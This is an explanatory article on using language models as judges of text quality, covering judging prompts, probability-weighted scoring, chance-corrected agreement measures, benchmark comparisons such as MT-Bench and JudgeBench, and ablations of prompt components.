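# Language models as judges of output quality, and why judging prompts work

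## What is a model judge, and how does a prompt produce a verdict?

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text or pick the better of two texts. The text is usually the output of another language model, and the verdict replaces a human rater's opinion. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge. They use it to compare chatbots, sort good training data from bad, and make labels for training new models.

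A judge of this kind needs no special training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes it as a powerful model paired with judging instructions. The same model may give different verdicts under another prompt, so a claim that a model is a good judge is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt. The practice spread in 2023. That year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

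### Preference labels and what they cost

A preference label is a record that a person prefers one output to another. Suppose two chatbots each write a travel blog post about Hawaii. A blog post has no answer key, so the developer shows both posts to someone, asks which is better, and stores the reply. With enough of these records, the developer can tell which chatbot people like more.

Collecting human votes is slow. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to get around 3,000 votes on answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, their test set of two-turn conversations. They gathered about 30,000 more in a month from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better reply. The votes also become outdated, because a new version of a chatbot writes new answers that nobody has compared.

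*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) compares the cost and speed of human and model judges. An English teacher charged US$140 to rate 200 short stories, and recruiting and rating took over a week. The best of OpenAI's InstructGPT models did the same job in a few hours for less than US$5. Human studies are also hard to repeat, since the original raters may be unavailable, and those who return have already seen the task. Human raters also often disagree. When three teachers rated how enjoyable each human-written story was on a scale of 1 to 5, all three gave the same score to fewer than one story in ten.

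### Why counting shared words fails

Automatic scoring is much older than model judges. BLEU, devised for machine translation, compares an output with a reference text. For each sequence length, usually one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then averages these shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE is a family of similar measures for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

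Such measures suit tasks where good outputs resemble each other, but good replies in a conversation can differ widely. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts enthusiastically and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

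To find out how often this sort of thing happens, researchers have people rate a set of texts, run the metric on the same texts, and compute a correlation between the two lists of scores. A correlation measures whether the texts that people rate higher also tend to get higher scores from the metric. It is 1 when the two always rise together, about 0 when knowing one score gives no help in guessing the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Three versions are common:

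- Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to lying on a straight line.
- Spearman's uses only the rank order of the texts.
- Kendall's goes through all pairs of texts, counts those that both lists put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.38 means that the two lists agree on the order of 69% of pairs, where coin flips would manage 50%.

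Liu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.36 between human ratings of replies to Twitter conversations and the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to two words. For ROUGE it was 0.12. When they split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.95. Even 0.36 overstates how well BLEU matches human ratings, since it fell to 0.20 once they removed punctuation and very common words such as "the". On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, they found no metric with a correlation distinguishable from zero. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports Pearson correlations of −0.88 for BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L on chatbots that talk about anything, so higher metric scores went with lower human ratings. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) still considers both metrics useful for surface-level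 checks, but describes their correlation with human judgement as often weak on complex or creative tasks.

Correlation with human ratings is also the usual test of a model judge, but it ignores the level of the scores. A judge that gives every text one point more than people do has a perfect correlation with them. The result also depends on which texts go into the calculation. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a correlation over all the texts in a dataset from one computed separately for each source document, across different systems' summaries of it, and then averaged. A judge that could only tell which articles are easy to summarise might do well when all the texts are pooled but would do badly on the per-document average.

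### The parts of a judging prompt

Zheng and colleagues printed the prompts they used, and the one for scoring a single answer is short enough to take apart.

The prompt opens with the task: act as an impartial judge and evaluate the quality of an AI assistant's response to a user's question. The criteria follow as a bare list: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must begin with a short explanation, be as objective as possible, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. The prompt ends with the user's question and the assistant's answer, with labels that mark where the answer starts and ends.

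The square brackets let a program find the rating in a paragraph of prose, and the labels separate the text being judged from the instructions. The list of criteria is the only guidance the judge gets on quality, and it doesn't cover how to weigh accuracy against creativity or what separates a 7 from an 8.

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) express judging as a formula, E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being judged, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ is the designer's chosen way of joining them, P is the language model, and E is the verdict. The formula is very general, which is appropriate because a model generates a verdict the same way it generates any other text.

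### From the prompt to a score

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. If a prompt ends with "Coherence (1-5):", almost all of the probability falls on the digits 1 to 5, and how it is divided among them is the raw form of the verdict.

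The software can turn the probabilities into a score in several ways. It can sample, drawing a digit at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a second run on the same text may give a different score. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely digit. Chiang and Lee tried a range of temperatures on their stories. Going from 1 to 0 lowered the average grammar score of the human-written stories from 4.22 to 4.07, but they still scored higher than the machine-written ones.

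A third option is to average the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. The table shows made-up probabilities for two answers.

| Score | Probability for answer A | Probability for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so a judge that reports only the most likely score rates them equally. The mean read-out multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. For answer A, that is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.63. For answer B, it is 4.23. The mean therefore shows a preference for B that is lost when the judge reports only the most likely score.

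*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judge models on two sets of human-labelled answer pairs. The mean picked the human favourite more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. Its advantage seems to come mostly from slight preferences that are lost when only the most likely digit is kept. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, the larger of the two sets. The mean picked the right answer on 69% of those tied pairs. Because a tie earned half a point in this test, breaking the ties should add between six and seven percentage points of accuracy, out of a total gain of about seven (from 72.2% to 79.3%). For GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the same calculation accounts for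 nearly all of a four-point gain. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually beats taking one digit, although the best score range varied by judge and dataset.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. The usual workaround is to sample the verdict many times and average the results, which approximates the mean those probabilities would give but costs more.

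When the prompt asks for an explanation before the score, the model computes the probabilities of the score's digits from text that includes the explanation. The software must also find the verdict within the model's output. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, but a simple search rule may catch only one of them. Designers therefore tell the model to end with a fixed phrase, or block every token that would break the required format. Blocking guarantees a verdict the software can read, but it can distort the probabilities the model would otherwise have produced.

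### Judging formats

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives one request and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues use the same criteria in their pairwise prompt as in their scoring prompt, and add instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Some designers leave out the tie option to force a choice, while others split it into "both good" and "both bad".

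In **single-answer scoring**, the judge receives one answer and returns a number or a pass/fail verdict. The simplest version is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. The probability the judge assigns to the token "Yes" can then serve as a score between 0 and 1.

The choice between these two depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing n systems with one another takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so the work grows roughly with the square of n. Six chatbots make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. On a test of 80 questions, twenty chatbots need 15,200 comparisons, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring each answer once takes only 1,600 calls, but two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model is replaced,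 much as two teachers may agree on which essay is better but mark on different scales. A compromise is to put both answers in one prompt and have the judge score each.

Either format can use **reference-guided grading**, in which the prompt includes a reference answer, known to be good or correct, for the judge to compare against. Zheng and colleagues used this for maths problems. They had the judge model solve each problem separately beforehand, then pasted its solution into the prompt as the reference.

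**Rubric grading** adds a written list of criteria, often with a description of what earns each score. A rubric for summaries might give a 5 only to those that cover every main point without a false statement, and a 3 to those that miss one main point. Gu and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme in which the judge rates accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 3, then gives an overall score from 1 to 5 based on those four ratings. A rubric takes work to write, and someone has to decide what quality consists of before the judge starts, a step that was missing from most early prompts.

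### Origins of the method

Several groups arrived at model judges within a few months of each other. In a paper submitted in January 2023, Chiang and Lee gave language models the same instructions, stories and questions as human raters. Three English teachers and four language models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers preferred the human stories on all four, as did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, the stronger of the two InstructGPT models in the study. The other two models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference, although developers had trained both to follow instructions.

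Text-davinci-003 agreed less closely with the teachers on individual stories. For the human-written stories, the Kendall correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.38 for relevance and 0.14 for grammar. This means they agreed on which of two stories was more relevant about 69% of the time, and on which was more grammatical about 57% of the time. The teachers also agreed little with one another on grammar. The experiment therefore supports using such a judge to tell a good source of stories from a bad one, but gives much less reason to trust its score for any particular story.

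GPTScore, which Fu and colleagues released in February 2023, scores a text by the probability a model assigns to it, without asking the model for a verdict in words. They assume that a model will assign a higher probability to a good text than to a bad one if the instructions describe what "good" means. To score the fluency of a summary, they put the article after an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary, then measure the probability of the existing summary. The score is the sum over its tokens of log p(token | instruction, article, earlier tokens). They tested 19 models on 37 datasets. Describing the task and the quality being scored could make the scores more reliable. Although OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, it did worse in most settings than the older text-davinci-001.

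In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) went back to asking for a score, and their procedure became a template for later work. A person writes a short description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence. The model then continues from the heading "Evaluation Steps:" to write its own instructions, for example to identify the article's key points and check whether the summary presents them in a logical order. The description, definition, steps, article and summary all go into one prompt, which ends in a form with a blank for the score. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Liu and colleagues used this average because the models tended to give nearly everything the same digit, often a 3, and gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities, so they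 estimated them by sampling 20 scores per summary.

On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. The best version of ROUGE reached 0.21, GPTScore 0.42, and UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, 0.47. Most of the improvement over ROUGE came from using a strong model as the judge, since GPT-4 still reached 0.50 without the mean read-out.

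The idea reached a wider public through LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023), which introduced a chatbot that students and researchers at several universities had trained for about $300. They did not run a large human study. Instead, they had GPT-4 write 80 questions and score each answer from Vicuna and four other chatbots out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points and ChatGPT's was 693, and LMSYS used that ratio for its headline claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality". In a note to the asterisk, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and maths. The MT-Bench study grew out of this post as an attempt to check GPT-4's verdicts against people's.

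The central test of a model judge is still to compare its verdicts with people's, according to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026). The paper adds that reliability varies a good deal with the dataset, the judge model and the property being evaluated.

The successful prompts contain oddly little detail. The MT-Bench prompt names six qualities and defines none of them. G-Eval defines coherence in a few lines and relies partly on a question from an older evaluation of summaries. Chiang and Lee did not specify what counts as a grammatical error, and one of the teachers in their study rejected ChatGPT's grammar ratings because it had counted punctuation mistakes, which she did not consider grammar. A person given one of these prompts would have to fill the gaps with their own sense of what makes an answer good, picked up over years of reading and talking. A language model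 also has to fill them with something, and its verdicts are close to human preferences surprisingly often.

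## How closely do model judges agree with people?

The MT-Bench study is the source of the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 human raters compare pairs of answers from six chatbots to the benchmark's 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question.

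| Raters compared (first-turn answers) | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| The majority of people and one person | 81% | 90% |
| Two raters voting at random | 33% | 50% |

The figure above 80% comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out every comparison that either the person or GPT-4 judged a tie. This excludes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties counted, GPT-4 and people agreed on about two thirds of votes. People agreed with each other no more often, at 63% on the first answers and 67% on the follow-ups, so the comparison with human agreement holds with or without ties.

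Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time when ties were left out, and an early version of Claude agreed 84% of the time. With ties counted, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 53% for Claude. Claude changed its verdict more often when the order of the answers changed. Those inconsistent verdicts were counted as ties, so the 84% figure excludes them.

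Agreement also depends on which chatbots the judge compares. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of the non-tied votes when the two chatbots were closely matched, and on nearly all of them when one was much better than the other. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so many of the comparisons were easy.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may therefore have overlooked something in some of these cases, although people can also give up a sound opinion because an explanation is fluent.

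### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high even when a judge has no skill. Suppose people label 90% of a chatbot's replies safe, and a judge calls every reply safe. The judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, even though it can't tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. p_e equals the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which one rater gives the label times the share to which the other rater gives it. In the example, p_e is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

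Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of raters and to ordered scales. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are nearly the same.

Given the chance rates in the table, GPT-4's agreement rates of 85% and 66% correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.49. The human rates correspond to 0.62 and about 0.45.

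*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, but that kappa was only 0.511, compared with raw agreement of 0.849. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement, which the paper attributes to chance agreement.

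Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common verdicts, that raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three, as the paper assumes, it gives 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to bring kappa down to 0.511. With two possible verdicts, both raters would have to favor the same one, each choosing it about 81% of the time, but the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

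Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on items that the person didn't label a tie, but their kappa seems to cover all the items. If a judge picks a winner where the person saw a tie, its kappa falls but its raw agreement doesn't change. If the three verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.511 would mean raw agreement of about 67% with ties counted, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

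Results on labels without ties support this explanation. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898. Chance correction alone would give a kappa of 0.91. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar match for a judge that decided whether chatbot replies broke a given rule. It agreed with six human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. On MT-Bench, then, chance accounts for roughly 15 of Gemini's 34 points. The rest mainly comes from judges and people disagreeing about whether two answers are equally good.

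### How agreement varies with the task

MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can tell which answer is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, several times each. From the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, they built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Because both answers came from the same model, writing style offered few clues about which was correct.

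The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when instructed to write its own answer first. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's performance as barely better than guessing. The test was especially hard for GPT-4o, which had written the answers. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The highest score on the original pairs was 81%, from o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

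By spring 2026, Norman and colleagues had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on the same pairs. The rise from 57% overstates the progress because the two studies used different prompts and scoring rules. GPT-4o itself scored 67% in the newer study, so 67% to 96% is the fairer comparison. That is still a very large gain, and the newer study had turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning.

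MT-Bench shows almost none of this progress, as kappa for some of the same judges makes clear:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |

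From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench but hardly changed on MT-Bench. The best raw agreement on MT-Bench in 2026 was 85%, the same as GPT-4's in 2023, although the two studies treated ties somewhat differently. Agreement on MT-Bench probably stalled because the human votes vary with who is rating, which even a better judge can't predict.

The order of the judges also changes between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. But Llama's fall to 0.283 on JudgeBench is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a judge can predict which answer people will like and still be poor at spotting the correct one.

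Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues covered a much wider range of tasks in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets with human ratings of, for example, grammar, translation quality, toxicity and the logic of arguments. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where these were available. GPT-4o agreed most with the human raters overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores.

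Agreement varies widely around those averages. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on choosing which of two answers followed an instruction, and −0.24 on one set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The safety score was low partly because models often refused to give a verdict, and the researchers replaced each refusal with a random verdict. The human raters also agreed poorly on that set, where a single rater's kappa with the pooled human label was only 0.27. But human disagreement doesn't explain every low score. On another set of chatbot replies, rated for two properties, people's kappa with their pooled label averaged 0.58, while GPT-4o's averaged 0.05.

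All 11 models matched the graded scores of non-experts better than those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* and found the same pattern. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of the questions and with the psychologists on 60%, but with lay people on 80% in both fields. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with the dietitians rose to 68% and with the psychologists to 64%, though with 25 questions a four-point gain could come from a single question. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

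The written explanations give some idea of why. Experts rejected answers with harmful advice, such as one that told a user what disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a patient could absorb.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer studies in health report better results on narrower questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered.

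Agreement varies by criterion as well as by field. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) looked at chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". Judging embellishment probably takes more interpretation than checking whether a reply refers someone to help.

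Model judges tend to agree most closely with people on tasks that give the judge something definite to check. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to knowledge questions into three categories. It matched human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88.

### Why human agreement is a yardstick and not a ceiling

Studies usually compare how closely a judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other. Judges exceed the human figure fairly often, so it isn't an upper limit. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students scored 100 replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one student 80% of the time and the same score as the other 62% of the time. The two students gave the same score 56% of the time.

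A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being wiser than anyone. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each person independently picks it 80% of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with each person 80% of the time. Its rate is higher because only one person's errors can cause a disagreement, rather than two people's.

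Zheng and colleagues make the same point with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge gets the highest possible score by always voting with the majority. In the MT-Bench table, that score is 81% with ties and 90% without, so GPT-4's 66% and 85% left room for improvement even though both were higher than the rates at which people agreed with each other.

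Many studies measure a judge's agreement with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings, and then compare it with the agreement between individual people. This favours the judge, because a pooled label is steadier than any one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by holding out one human rater and comparing that person, like the judge, with the median of other people's ratings. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo fell significantly below this human baseline on every criterion, even on items where people largely agreed.

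Ties also complicate comparisons of how often judges and people agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two strong model judges compared research ideas. The judges gave the same verdict as a person 64% to 65% of the time, while two people gave the same verdict as each other 44% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. Directly opposite preferences were rare, at about 10% or less for every pairing.

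Some judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another, even by kappa, a stricter measure than correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items with three human annotations each. People had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa that put them in the top tier. The other nine tended to give higher scores when people did, but their scores didn't match people's closely enough.

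High agreement with people is less useful when the human labels are poor. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share biases. Human raters may prefer an answer because it is long or sounds plausible, and a judge with the same preference will score higher on agreement.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Developers often only want to know which of two systems is better, and a judge can get this right even if it makes many mistakes on single answers.

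Suppose system A gives the better answer on a share p of questions, and the judge picks the better answer with probability a, whichever system wrote it. The judge will then report a win rate for A of

1/2 + (2a − 1)(p − 1/2)

If A is better on 60% of questions and the judge is right 75% of the time, the reported win rate is 55%. The judge's errors halve A's lead over 50%, from ten points to five, but A still comes out ahead. The smaller lead takes more questions to distinguish from random variation. By the usual standard of two standard errors, a ten-point lead needs about 100 questions and a five-point lead about 400.

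A judge can also rank systems correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this by having 13 judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as right or wrong. One judge was a simple program that accepted any answer containing the reference answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.64 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, a small language model, reached 0.66 and 0.98 on the same two measures.

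The scores were less reliable. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement scored a model more than 10 points above or below the human score. Such a judge may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for reporting how many questions a model answers correctly.

The formula assumes that mistakes affect every system equally. Position effects, length effects, or a preference for a particular system's style can violate that assumption. Adding more questions won't help then, because the same error recurs on each one.

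In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 match-ups that people had also voted on. Agreement on single match-ups was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217, but two judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as people did. Two others each matched people on 30 pairs, and the fifth matched them on 21, where coin flips would average 18. The two cheapest judges agreed with people more closely than two larger models from Anthropic. A majority vote of all five matched people on 32 pairs, fewer than the best single judges.

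A judge may rank systems well because they are easy to tell apart. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), judges rating the relevance of search results had trouble ranking closely matched search systems, and they severely underestimated systems that weren't built on language models. A developer comparing a new version with the previous one usually faces a small difference, so a judge's success at separating strong systems from weak ones is weak evidence that it can make that comparison.

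The judge that agrees best with people on single answers does not necessarily give the best ranking of systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ordered a set of judges by each measure and got substantially different results. It therefore makes sense to choose a judge for ranking systems by how well it ranks them, and to use kappa on individual answers when the judge will give verdicts on those.

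## Which parts of a judging prompt make a difference?

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, keep everything else the same, and measure how the results change. In a judging prompt, the component might be the list of criteria or the reference answer. Researchers usually measure how closely the model's verdicts still match human ones.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed both of these components, separately and together. Their test set, BiGGen-Bench, covers nine kinds of open-ended task, including reasoning and tool use, with handwritten criteria for each item. The full prompt gives the judge the request, the answer to score, a reference answer that deserves a 5, the quality to assess, and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then a score. The table shows how well the average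 of five sampled scores correlated with human scores.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Without the criteria | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Without either | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered the correlation more than removing the reference answer did, and removing both lowered it by far more than the two separate losses combined. For GPT-4o, the correlation fell by 0.075 without the criteria and by 0.028 without the reference, a total of 0.103, but it fell by 0.179 without either. The criteria and the reference therefore seem to give the judge some of the same information, so each can partly make up for the other's absence. Removing one component at a time can make each look less important than it is.

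Removing both the criteria and the reference barely changed the judges' consistency. Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4o's five scores of the same answer was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 without them. A judge can lose much of its agreement with people and still give nearly the same score every time, so rerunning it to check its stability would not reveal the loss of agreement.

A rubric doesn't need to describe every score. When Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at least as well as when they described all five. The judge could apparently infer what 2, 3 and 4 meant from those two descriptions.

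The way the researchers obtained the final score mattered about as much as the reference answer. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 when the software always took the most likely token, 0.647 when it took the most common of five sampled scores, and 0.666 when it averaged the five. Written feedback before the score made almost no difference with the full prompt (0.666 with feedback, 0.664 without), but it helped when the criteria and reference were missing (0.487 with feedback, 0.422 without).

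### How much detail a prompt needs

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and newer judges may need less guidance. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with three levels of prompt. The base prompt contains little more than the task and the scale. The short version adds fuller instructions and three or four worked examples. The long version adds an explanation of each score or category, a set of principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. They tried every combination of prompt and model, along with four rating scales or two levels of reasoning effort, so they could vary one choice and keep the others fixed.

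In the rating tasks, the judges scored about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. At least ten people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. For sentiment, adding detail to the prompt barely changed the judges' agreement with the human ratings (alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964). For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.941 with the long one. People also agreed with each other less about toxicity (alpha 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), so there was more ambiguity for the instructions to resolve. But most of the improvement on toxicity came from one poorly suited scale that the long prompt made easier to interpret.

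In the grading task, the judges decided whether answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were right. The prompt included the correct answer to each question. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and neither prompt detail nor reasoning effort changed it much. Prompt detail did change the kind of mistake they made. The share of errors that consisted of passing a wrong answer, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

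The change in leniency is small in absolute terms. An accuracy of 96.5% means about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. Roughly 17 of those errors would be wrong answers passed under the base prompt, compared with 11 under the long one. With the long prompt, the judge would also reject about six more correct answers, so it would pass about 12 fewer answers in total, a drop of two percentage points. That could reverse a comparison between two closely matched systems if different studies had graded them with different prompts.

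The accuracy figure probably overstates how accurate the judges are, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. They judged only the other 47 answers by hand.

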